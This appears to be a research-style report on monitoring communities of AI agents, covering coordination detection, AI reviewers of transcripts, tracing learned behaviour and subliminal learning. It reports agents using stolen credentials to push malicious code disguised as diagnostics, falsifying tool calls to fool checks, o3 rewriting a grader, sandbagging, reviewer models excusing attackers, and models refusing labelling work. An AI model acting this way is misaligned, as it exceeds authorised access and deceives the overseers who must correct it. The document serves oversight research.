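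Investigators can also combine evidence from several kinds of action. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One adds the evidence together in a single network, as in the example, and the other keeps a separate layer for each kind of action. Separate layers make it easier to see whether a cluster depends on one kind of action or several.

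The method has produced plausible results on social media. In online discussion of the 2024 US election, *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) identified a dense cluster of accounts with similar sharing patterns, clearly separate from the rest. Many of them also had nearly identical profile pictures and descriptions, which supports the finding because the researchers had not used profiles to pick out the accounts.

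For agents, a shared store's request logs would be a good source of data. Two agents that fetch the same obscure entry would count as sharing an action even if neither posted a message, so the network could include silent readers that an ordinary interaction graph leaves out. However, the network would miss agents that split a job and do different things, as the agents attacking Hugging Face did when they worked in separate "lanes".

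### Clusters without coordination

The figure of 1 in 80 depends on the agents acting independently, which is doubtful if they run on the same model. As Reid and colleagues point out, one flaw in a model or its instructions can appear in every copy. Copies can also share harmless habits, such as the branch name that many agents chose in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

Suppose A to E are the only agents in the invented community with a particular task. All five created "lantern-7" and four contacted the obscure address, so these may be the model's usual steps for that task. If the monitor calculated the weights among these five agents alone, the weight would fall to 0 for "lantern-7" and 0.2 for the address, and the cluster would disappear.

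But that calculation would also hide real coordination among the five. A better test is to give the same task to isolated copies of the model. If most of them also create "lantern-7" and contact the address, the cluster can be explained without assuming that A, B and C were in touch. If none do, the cluster is much stronger evidence of coordination, though the agents might still have read the same web page instead of one another's messages.

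Timing can mislead for a similar reason. Agents that start together on the same task may reach the same step within seconds. A cluster is more suspicious if its members started hours apart and still acted in the same minute, but an outside event could also explain that. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to one seller after a small price cut. A co-action network would show these buyers as a dense cluster, even though each had only reacted to the price.

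Several agents may also belong to one person who gave them all the same instructions. Finding this out could be useful on a forum where each account is supposed to be independent, since one person with many accounts can make an opinion or product look more popular than it is. But this discovery would not show that any agent had disobeyed its operator.

### A change in the mix of models

A community may also change because agents built on a different model join it. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied this by running five versions of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four versions each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in all five.

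The agents could talk, trade credits and vote on new laws. They could also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules forbade all three. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The table gives the share of each model's actions that were punches, thefts or arson.

| Model | Town with only this model | Mixed town |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
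| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, and three survived in the mixed town. In the Grok town, every agent died within four days. Every agent also died in the GPT-5-mini town, where the agents broke few rules but barely cooperated.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents partly adopt the norms of those around them. The best evidence is the change in the Grok agents, which committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town. At the rate in their own town, they would have committed about 105.

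However, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and agents running on the same model could behave very differently. The three Gemini agents there had violation rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent, and two of them committed 216 of the town's 237 violations. Given this variation, the Grok agents' particular roles, or chance, could explain some of the drop. The Grok town also lasted only four days, so its rate may reflect an unusually violent start.

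The evidence that Claude agents behaved worse in mixed communities is much weaker. It consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent.

The total number of violations in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the agents may have become more restrained, but seven of the ten died during the run, which could also have flattened the curve. A monitor should therefore track violations per active agent as well as the total.

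The choice of what to count also matters. The Claude town had no punches, thefts or fires, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none when the town's records showed that it had some. The researchers used a language model to search the logs for deception and checked its findings against the records. In the mixed town, they confirmed only 12 of the model's 28 flags.

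The towns began to differ clearly within the first week, which the researchers see as a reason to look for early warnings. Their results come from one representative run of each town, although they report that repeated runs were broadly similar. They used cheaper versions of the companies' models and do not claim to have shown what caused the differences. Even so, the Grok result is a good reason not to assume that a baseline from a single-model test will fit a mixed community. An operator should collect a baseline from the mixture it uses, and check it again whenever a model is added, removed or updated.

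### Agents that belong to different organisations

To use any of these methods, someone needs data from much of the group. If A, B and C in the invented community belonged to three different companies, each company would see one of its agents contact an odd address and create an oddly named file, but none could compare its agent with the other two. Reid and colleagues use the term "population-scale monitoring gap" for this problem, in which an organisation can see everything its own agents do but not the larger pattern they are part of.

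Companies that deploy agents under shared rules could combine their records. They would need a common way to identify agents, and a log that nobody could alter without the others noticing. Reid and colleagues also recommend that each company sign the records of its own agents. A signature commits the company to a record's accuracy, but it does not prove that the recorded action took place, and the company could still leave actions out.

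Some companies may prefer not to monitor their pricing agents, because collusion between agents would raise the companies' profits at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by about 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit means of communicating. Reid and colleagues argue that the shared rules should make monitoring compulsory, because companies have little reason to report such behaviour themselves.

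An online marketplace can detect collusion more easily because it can see every seller's prices. It could look for prices that repeatedly rise together and automatically suspend trading when it finds them. It would still have to rule out ordinary causes, such as a rise in the wholesale price.

On the open internet, agents may interact without a marketplace or other platform between them, so nobody automatically sees the whole group. Organisations could volunteer to pool their data, or try to infer the wider pattern from the part they can see, but methods for doing this are at an early stage. Small clusters would be especially hard to find. An organisation that sees a random tenth of the agents will see both members of only about one pair in a hundred, and all three members of about one trio in a thousand. Larger clusters are easier to detect, because the same organisation would still see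 about 30 members of a cluster of 300.

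## How reliable are AI reviewers that read agents' messages and logs?

A statistical detector can show that an agent's messages differ from those of its peers, but finding out why requires reading them. Agent communities can produce far more text than people can read, so companies and investigators give much of this work to AI reviewers, which are language models that read and judge other agents' messages or transcripts.

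GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how frontier AI companies monitor the agents they use for their own work. An AI model reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious activity. A person then decides whether the flagged activity is a real concern and how to respond. Because this review happens after the agents have acted, it may limit further damage but cannot prevent the first harmful act.

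### Judging by a rule

An anomaly detector measures how far an agent is from a norm, while an AI reviewer compares what the agent wrote or did with a rule. For example, the rule might be that agents may use only the credentials their operator gave them. A reviewer with this rule could have flagged the hundredth message offering Hugging Face credentials on OpenAI's improvised board as readily as the first, even after such messages had become normal there. It could also have distinguished an agent that used the credentials from one that mentioned them only to warn others against using them, which a simple text search can't do.

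However, someone has to write the rule, and a reviewer may overlook misconduct that the rule does not cover. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes the work involved. The researchers wrote an informal description of each behaviour and had Anthropic's model Claude Fable expand it into a detailed rubric. Each rubric contained a definition, a procedure for deciding whether the behaviour was present, worked examples, a format for the verdict and a threshold for calling a case severe. The reviewer could also mark a transcript as a "tough call". The researchers corrected the rubrics by hand, tried them on 100 randomly chosen runs and rewrote them after checking cases that the reviewer had called severe.

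Peter Stöckli's team at GitHub uses AI agents to find security flaws in software. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), he says that too many instructions can now hold a model back. His team compares different versions of its instructions and drops any addition that brings no visible benefit.

Text searches are still useful for sorting messages by form. Wijk and colleagues used them to sort the entries on the board, since agents often began a message with a word such as "ASK" or "HOLD". Such a search takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it could not show which project a message belonged to. Most messages made little sense to anyone who didn't know what the sender was working on.

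To supply that context, the investigators had a model go through the transcripts in sections. In each section, it picked out and summarised the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important the agent had read. A second model then sorted the messages into projects. Even so, this model often confused messages about tampering with transcripts with messages about tricking the scorer directly, and the investigators merged the two categories.

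### Instructions and training

How well a reviewer detects an agent's misalignment also depends on where the misalignment comes from. *The Arbiter Agent* tested AI reviewers in five conversation conditions, with five tool configurations and two models. Misalignment that came from instructions was the easiest to detect, and misalignment trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, was the hardest.

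This is another reason to be cautious about tests in which researchers tell some agents to misbehave. An operator that has given its agents proper instructions is more likely to worry about faults that came from training, and reviewers may be worse at detecting those than at detecting instructed misbehaviour.

Giving the reviewer a logging tool raised its detection rate (recall) but lowered its precision. That trade may be worth making if a person checks every flag, but not if the operator's software automatically disconnects flagged agents.

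### A test against human labels

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how often AI reviewers agree with people, using transcripts from METR's *MALT* (2025). METR, which tests the abilities and behaviour of AI agents, had begun using AI reviewers to look for cheating in its tests. It built MALT because it had no transcripts with known answers on which to check these reviewers. Human reviewers labelled the transcripts, which include misbehaviour that arose naturally, misbehaviour that METR had prompted, and many runs that the human reviewers confirmed were harmless.

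The test covered reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does worse than it could. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's original test with the two models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the instructions close to METR's so they could compare the results.

At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging.

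In one of the easier cases, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a program to solve a programming contest problem. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, and changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would "believe every submission is correct". Every model in the test agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward hacking. The transcript contained both the altered function and an explanation of its purpose, so a reviewer had little to work out.

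The sandbagging cases contained fewer clues because researchers usually produced them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing those instructions from its written reasoning. The 80 per cent figure is fairly encouraging because the best reviewers could often recognise sandbagging without an open statement of the plan. But these agents had still been told to misbehave, and the result may not carry over to a model that learned to underperform in training. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue.

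The transcripts also came from agents working on set tasks in software and AI research, so the results may not carry over to misconduct that is spread across several agents.

### Catching every case or estimating how many there are

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case of misconduct, the more false alarms they had to sort through. As with anomaly detectors, this problem is greatest when misconduct is rare. They conclude that the models they tested are not feasible where it is very important to catch nearly all misconduct, but they consider them extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

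Such an estimate is possible because a reviewer's errors partly cancel out in the total. If q is the share of transcripts that the reviewer flags, d its detection rate and f its false alarm rate, then:

estimated share of misbehaving agents = (q − f) / (d − f)

If 60 of 1,000 agents are sandbagging and the reviewer performs as in the test, with d at 80 per cent and f at 5 per cent, it flags 48 of the 60 and 47 of the other 940. About half of these 95 flags are wrong, but the formula still gives the correct share of agents sandbagging, (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 6 per cent.

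The accuracy of the estimate depends on the two error rates, which may change when the reviewer is used on a new kind of transcript. If the false alarm rate in this example were really 7 per cent, the reviewer would flag about 114 agents. An operator who still assumed a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would estimate that 8.5 per cent of the agents were sandbagging.

When misconduct is rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate of how common it is. If only 2 agents in 1,000 were sandbagging, a false alarm rate of 5.2 per cent instead of 5 would more than double the estimate. Hall and Thompson's favourable conclusion is therefore convincing for common faults, such as cheating on difficult tests, but much less so for rare ones.

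Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, although Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have worked. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safety filters also interfered with work by Wijk and colleagues until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. Operators should count refusals separately from transcripts judged free of wrongdoing, because models may be especially likely to refuse transcripts that contain a lot of hacking.

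### GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator

The largest published example of AI review is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators, Greenblatt and METR's Wijk and Cotra, had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. By their last visit, OpenAI had raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

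The investigators carried out twelve searches of the full set, each for one type of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving humans. Each search worked like this:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections short enough for the model to take in at once.
2. It listed the most relevant entries in each section, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others. It looked up the surrounding text where necessary.
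4. That agent wrote a report with its conclusions and the most striking examples, which the investigators then checked as far as they could.

The AI agents' reports came to well over a thousand pages. They were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to use much of the material on large joint projects and team structures, even though the searches on those topics had finished.

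Some of the AI agents' mistakes were basic. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims proved unfounded when checked, although it also found some real conflicts between agents.

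When searching for tampering, the reviewers also missed several transcripts with falsified tool calls, including the transcript of the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators think the tampering was often too complex for GPT-5.6 Sol to follow, because much of it happened in programs running in the background.

### Taking the agent's side

GPT-5.6 Sol also often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, and described the change as temporary network diagnostics. The AI agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

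The investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case again. It suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had got approval from the other agents on the message board. It added that, as far as the attacker knew, the code's owner might have approved too. Neither reviewer clearly lied, but anyone relying on their accounts would have thought the incident was much less serious than it was.

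A transcript consists largely of one agent's own reasoning, which may explain why a summary of it repeats the agent's excuses. A more precise rule could help, such as one under which only the operator or the owner of a system can authorise access, so that approval from other agents doesn't count. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by changing their instructions, but they still believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

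This tendency may have affected one of the investigation's more reassuring findings, that agents seldom reasoned about hiding from humans. The same AI reviewers ran the searches behind that finding, and they may have described deceptive behaviour too charitably. The investigators also read examples themselves, and OpenAI's researchers had formed a similar impression, but they could all still have missed strong evidence if it occurred in only a few places.

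### Could the reviewers have been deceptive?

Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies from GPT-5.6 Sol, but they were not confident that they would have detected any, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model and had cooperated in activity they knew was outside their task. The investigators were also concerned that reading so many examples of agents working together might make a reviewer more inclined to side with the agents.

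There is no direct evidence that this happened, and ordinary mistakes explain the known errors well enough. It is hard to rule out, though, because the investigators would have had to check the reviewers' accounts against transcripts they had no time to read.

Agents may also try to mislead a reviewer. OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls to fool a check they expected. No such check existed, so nobody knows whether they would have succeeded, but the attempts are good evidence that an operator shouldn't treat a transcript as a neutral record when the agent that produced it expects a review.

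### Too much text for people

In their defence, the investigators write that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI, and a rough calculation supports them. A transcript of one million tokens contains about 750,000 words of English, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days could have read about four such transcripts. If all 1,300 transcripts were only that long, reading them would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

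The calculation probably understates the difficulty, because many transcripts were longer and full of code and abbreviations. A small random sample might have been enough to show that most participants knew the attack was out of scope, but three people would have been lucky to find rare behaviour that way, or to work out how hundreds of agents had divided up a project.

This is a good argument for using AI reviewers, but it does not make their conclusions more accurate. Some conclusions are much easier to trust than others. A person can look up a message that a reviewer quotes, but would have to repeat the whole search to confirm that something never happened. Judgements about motive are difficult even with the right passage, since the investigators often could not interpret a snippet without much more context.

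METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar division in other work. AI agents could complete large software projects where progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of adversaries. An AI reviewer needs some of those weaker skills to decide whether another agent is hiding something.

### Checks on the reviewers

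Wijk and colleagues tested parts of their analysis and got the best results on narrow factual questions. The investigators reconstructed times in the table with help from AI agents, because the transcripts did not record when each action happened.

| Task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find who wrote a message | 100 random messages | Found the exact action for 93, and a likely author for 6 more |
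| Reconstruct the time of an action | About 139,000 known times, each hidden in turn | Half were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent within 5 minutes |
| The same | 20 true times supplied by OpenAI | Within a few minutes |
| Find agents that considered alerting a human | A closer look at the 10 cases found | Between 3 and 6 were real |
| Find falsified tool calls | Cases that came to light separately | Missed several |

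The test with 139,000 known times overstates the method's accuracy, because these times tend to occur close together. Where known times were sparse, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The 20 times from OpenAI are better evidence because they came from outside the transcripts, but 20 is a small sample.

Having someone else repeat the work also exposed errors. On their second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, the investigators tried to identify who wrote 15 messages about the attack and succeeded for 3. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and identified the writers of 6, so the first search had missed at least half of the writers it could have found.

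Testing AI reviewers on known cases is the best-supported way to check their reliability. MALT made it possible to calculate both a detection rate and a false alarm rate, which can't be calculated from a reviewer's reports alone. The labels showing which cases contain misconduct need to come from people or some other independent record. A reader of *Building black box scheming monitors* objected that its test was partly circular, because AI monitors had supplied the labels and other AI monitors were likely to agree with them. The researchers broadly accepted this. Even good test cases cover only the kinds of misconduct they contain, so an operator would need new ones as its agents' work changes.

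Spot-checking a sample of the flagged transcripts lets a person estimate the reviewer's precision, but it doesn't reveal the cases the reviewer missed. To find those, the person also has to read transcripts that the reviewer passed, which is slow when misconduct is rare. If 2 in every 1,000 of those transcripts contain misconduct, a random sample of 100 has only an 18 per cent chance of including any misconduct.

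The best spot checks test a claim directly instead of asking for a second opinion. At GitHub, a person checks every flaw the AI agents find before the team reports it, and each report includes a working demonstration. According to Help Net Security, 95 per cent of the flaws the team reports get fixed. Stöckli credits this partly to the checks and partly to his team's willingness to answer questions and help with repairs. A monitor's operator can test some accusations in a similar way. If a reviewer claims that an agent falsified a tool call, the operator can look for the real command in a log that the agent could not alter, but no comparable demonstration exists for a claim that the agent meant to deceive.

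Less evidence supports using a different model as a second reviewer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptical verifier of cases that the first reviewer had rated severe. This can remove false alarms, but a verifier that sees only flagged cases cannot catch cases the first reviewer missed. A second model also helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

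GPT-5.6 Sol gave both opinions on the malicious code at Hugging Face, and the second was even milder than the first. The episode shows a risk of asking the same model twice, but it doesn't test whether asking a different model would help. It is also unclear whether models are more lenient towards models from their own company, which Hall and Thompson have only begun to study.

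## How can one trace what agents learn from one another?

When a reviewer finds the same forbidden trick in fifty transcripts, tracing can help show whether the agents copied it or each worked it out alone. If they copied it, the operator can check every other agent that read the message it came from.

An agent may learn a fact from another agent, such as a password, or a technique, such as a way around a test. It may also pick up a disposition, such as a readiness to ignore certain rules.

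### Four routes

Messages are the most direct route. They also leave the clearest record, because they have a sender and often a named recipient.

Agents can also learn from shared files and shared memory, a store of notes that agents write for later use. The agent that wrote a note may have stopped running long before another agent reads it. After 13 July, a later set of OpenAI's agents rediscovered the improvised message board and, according to Wijk and colleagues, adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages. An agent can also learn from its own earlier messages. When some agents' software environments reset, the agents lost their recent memory, but their messages stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages that it did not remember sending.

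A reusable skill is a package of instructions, often with working code, that an agent loads when it has a suitable task. An agent can use a skill without understanding how it works, so skills can spread a technique to agents that could not have invented it.

In all these cases, the agent learns by reading. The text becomes part of its context, which is everything the model can take into account when it writes its next words, but the model's weights don't change. Once the run ends, the knowledge is gone unless the agent has saved it somewhere. Training on another model's output does change the weights, and this affects every agent that later runs on the trained model, even though none of them has read the original text.

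### Who wrote it, who read it and who used it

To show that one agent learned a trick from another, an investigator needs to know that the other agent wrote the trick down, the learner read it, and the learner used it, in that order.

The name on a message on OpenAI's board did not prove who had posted it, so Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for the command that had posted it. Readers were harder to identify because agents usually saw messages in long listings and might not take in every one. On the evening of 9 July, one agent noted that the main listing had reached 14 megabytes, roughly the length of 20 novels. The investigators therefore counted a message as read only if the agent had engaged with it in some non-trivial way.

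This rule leaves out thousands of chance exposures, but it also makes it hard to distinguish reading a message from acting on it. An agent that read a message and ignored it would probably be missing from the data, and an investigator needs such agents to work out how persuasive the message was.

The investigators measured influence by having GPT-5.6 Sol rate each read from 1 to 5 according to how much the reader changed what it was doing. They squared the ratings, so a 5 counted as much as twenty-five 1s. By this measure, the most influential message was a bundle of code that an agent posted at about 17:00 on 9 July. However, the ratings are only one model's judgement, and the investigators were concerned that its summaries exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

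The investigators ordered events by reconstructed times, which were usually accurate to within seconds but occasionally off by hours. One agent appeared to have falsified a tool call before the board existed. The investigators think this was a data error, but such errors can make an agent that copied a behaviour appear to have started it.

### Checking for missing transcripts

The investigators built a database of about 110,000 messages by matching reads to writes. This is more than the agents posted, probably mainly because it includes messages they tried and failed to post.

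A database built from transcripts can't show which transcripts are missing, so the test on 100 random messages from the board checked for gaps. An AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more.

Of the 100 randomly sampled messages, 99 came from agents in the dataset, which suggests that it included nearly all the agents that wrote on the board. If those agents had written only 95 per cent of the messages, a sample of 100 would include 99 or more of theirs only about 4 per cent of the time. To judge how complete the transcripts were, the investigators used the 93 messages that exactly matched an action in them. They put the true share of such messages at a bit over 90 per cent, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent. Some of the missing actions took place after an agent's transcript broke off, or in a period that a reset had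 wiped from it.

The earlier search traced only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, which exposed a serious gap in the first set of transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages, traced a quarter of them and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then supplied a much larger set. Without the test, the investigators might have tried to trace how ideas spread using transcripts that lacked most of the relevant activity.

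Even the final test covered only one board, which OpenAI estimates carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication in the package store. But agents also exchanged files through outside services, and an agent that learned a trick that way could appear to have invented it independently.

### One technique in 96 transcripts

The investigators followed one technique, a way of falsifying tool calls, from agent to agent. On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent announced on the board that it had falsified a call, and posted a package of code for others to reuse. Several agents tested the package and reported their results, and some extended it. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had falsified a call. Better versions followed on 11 July. Falsified calls eventually appeared in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent of the dataset.

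The transcripts show agents fetching the shared code, running it and reporting back, which is strong evidence that many of these agents were copying. But at least three agents seem to have managed the same thing before the announcement. One of their transcripts ends about 22 seconds later, probably because the attempt crashed the agent's own system. The other two do not seem to have posted anything as easy to use, which may be why their methods didn't spread. The reconstructed times may also be wrong, and these agents may not have been the first.

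Deleting the package on 9 July would probably have slowed the spread considerably without ending it. The three early cases may also understate how many agents could have found the technique alone, because once a working version was on the board, the others had little reason to invent their own.

Mailboxes are a more innocent example of the same mixture. These were folders on the board in which other agents could leave messages for the owner. An agent created the first clear one at 21:13 on 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent found the board too crowded and decided to introduce mailboxes, which it thought were a new convention. The investigators think it had the idea independently. Roughly eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared. Within seven minutes, an agent had inspected it and decided to copy the convention, which is the earliest clear case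 of copying the investigators found. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

Someone who knew only when each folder appeared could easily have assumed that every mailbox derived from the first. The agents' written reasoning showed that only one agent had copied the idea and the others had come up with it themselves.

An agent can still be wrong about where an idea came from. PHASEONE10841, which started the main board, came to believe that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time as it had, although its own messages had inspired many of them. It also did not know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier.

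### Copying or similarity?

When many agents run on the same model and face the same obstacle, some are likely to find the same solution without any contact. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this kind of similarity may explain why OpenAI's agents often understood one another's cryptic messages immediately, since they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

Tracing is also difficult because agents choose what to read. An agent that is stuck may search a message board for help, while one that is making progress has little reason to. The stuck agent is also more likely to try a forbidden trick, whatever it reads.

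In social network research, "homophily" is the tendency of similar individuals to associate, and "contagion" is the spread of behaviour from one individual to another. Shalizi and Thomas proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) that observational data on who is connected to whom and how each individual behaves are generally not enough to separate the two.

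Suppose an agent posts a trick where 200 other agents can read it. Of the 80 that read the post, 24 (30 per cent) adopt the trick. Of the 120 that do not read it, 12 (10 per cent) adopt the trick anyway.

If the readers resemble the non-readers in every other way, about 10 per cent of them, or 8 agents, would have found the trick without the post. The post then accounts for the other 16 adoptions. If the readers were already more likely to be stuck, it accounts for fewer. Suppose that the operator's records also show which agents were stuck before the post appeared:

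| | Readers that adopted the trick | Non-readers that adopted the trick |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stuck | 22 of 60 | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Not stuck | 2 of 20 | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Total | 24 of 80 | 12 of 120 (10%) |

Judging by the adoption rates among non-readers, about 12 of the 60 stuck readers and 1 of the 20 other readers would have adopted the trick without the post. That is 13 of the 24 adoptions, so the post accounts for only about 11.

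The figure would fall further if, for example, the stuck readers had been stuck longer than the stuck non-readers. It would rise if some non-readers had heard about the trick from readers, because the post would then have caused some of the non-readers' adoptions too.

Statisticians call this kind of comparison matching, and Aral and colleagues developed a version of it for social networks. Matching can correct only for recorded differences. An operator with full transcripts can tell fairly well which agents were stuck, but an observer of a public forum usually can't.

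### Similarity without learning on Moltbook

A group of agents can become more alike even if none of them learns anything. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 topical forums on Moltbook over about 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more similar in 12 forums and significantly less similar in 8. On average, similarity grew within the forums, while the platform as a whole became more diverse.

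Newcomers already resembled the forum they joined, and agents whose posts fitted in remained active for longer. Agents that stayed for a long time did not grow more alike, as they would be expected to if they were picking up each other's habits. The researchers conclude that the forums developed their own character through who joined and who stayed.

Their evidence about newcomers is weaker than it may seem. They compared each newcomer's first post with posts in the forum it chose and in another forum picked at random. A post about finance will resemble other posts in a finance forum, whatever its author's style.

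The finding about long-standing members is more useful for tracing, and it agrees with another study of Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents there were slow to change and adapted very little to those they interacted with. But both studies measured the language of posts, and an agent could copy a trick without writing any differently.

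The same doubt about cause applies to the hostility that Feng and colleagues saw spreading within Moltbook threads. It also applies to Chirper, another social network for AI agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines whether Chirper agents in the same community grew alike or were already similar when they began following each other.

### Experiments and telltale details

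Unlike an outside observer, an operator can run experiments. It could show a harmless post, such as a suggestion for naming files, to a randomly chosen half of its agents and hide it from the rest. Random selection should make the groups similar in other ways, such as how many agents are stuck, so if far more agents in the first group followed the suggestion, that would be good evidence of copying. The operator would have to keep the groups apart, because agents that had seen the post might tell the others.

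Testing a dangerous technique this way would be reckless, so the experiment would have to use a harmless one, such as a way of naming files. Because agents may copy a useful cheat more readily, the experiment would give only a rough idea of how fast misconduct might spread.

Arbitrary details can help an operator trace copying after the fact. If a post contains a misspelt file name or a pointless step and an agent that read it repeats the detail, the agent probably copied the post. The operator should check that isolated copies of the same model don't make the same mistake. Timing within a single transcript is also evidence. An agent that fails for hours, reads a post and immediately switches to the trick in it has probably learned from the post, especially if its reasoning mentions the source.

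### Learning from unrelated data

These methods rely on an investigator recognising what passed from one agent to another. That may be impossible when a developer trains one model on another's output.

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses their basic design:

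1. Give a model a trait through an instruction such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Discard any answers that refer to the trait.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student 50 questions designed to bring out the trait, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and count how often it appears in the answers.

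The student never sees the instruction about cats, but after training only on numbers, it may give answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" (an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open model from Qwen. Code and written reasoning can also carry a trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers have transferred capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

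The effect is most consistent when the teacher and the student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If two models start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, even if the outputs are unrelated to the trait. Their attempts to pass traits between models with different starting weights failed, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary.

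In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that it is not. They mainly used small models called Pythia. Some versions of Pythia have the same starting weights but saw their training data in a different order, and others have different starting weights. They gave each teacher a favourite animal and trained students on filtered numbers that the teacher had generated. Control students were trained on numbers from a model with no added preference.

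The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than every control student was. For those students only, it also gives the median increase in that probability compared with a matching control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
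| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore does not require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. The last three rows make the effect look larger than it typically was, because the medians leave out more than 80 per cent of the students. The effect was still too common to be chance. When the starting weights and data order both differed, 5,010 students beat every control, while a statistical test estimated that chance would produce no more than 586 such students in 95 per cent of cases. In one of these students, the probability rose by 61 points.

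The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. Developers would normally avoid such training, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

However, the base model mattered much less with another training method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word at every point. In the main comparison of Pythia models, every student became more likely than its control to name the teacher's animal, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

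The effect occurs partly because the teacher assigns a probability to the animal's name even where the text never mentions it. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each point, removing animal names from the calculation greatly weakened the effect, though some of it remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

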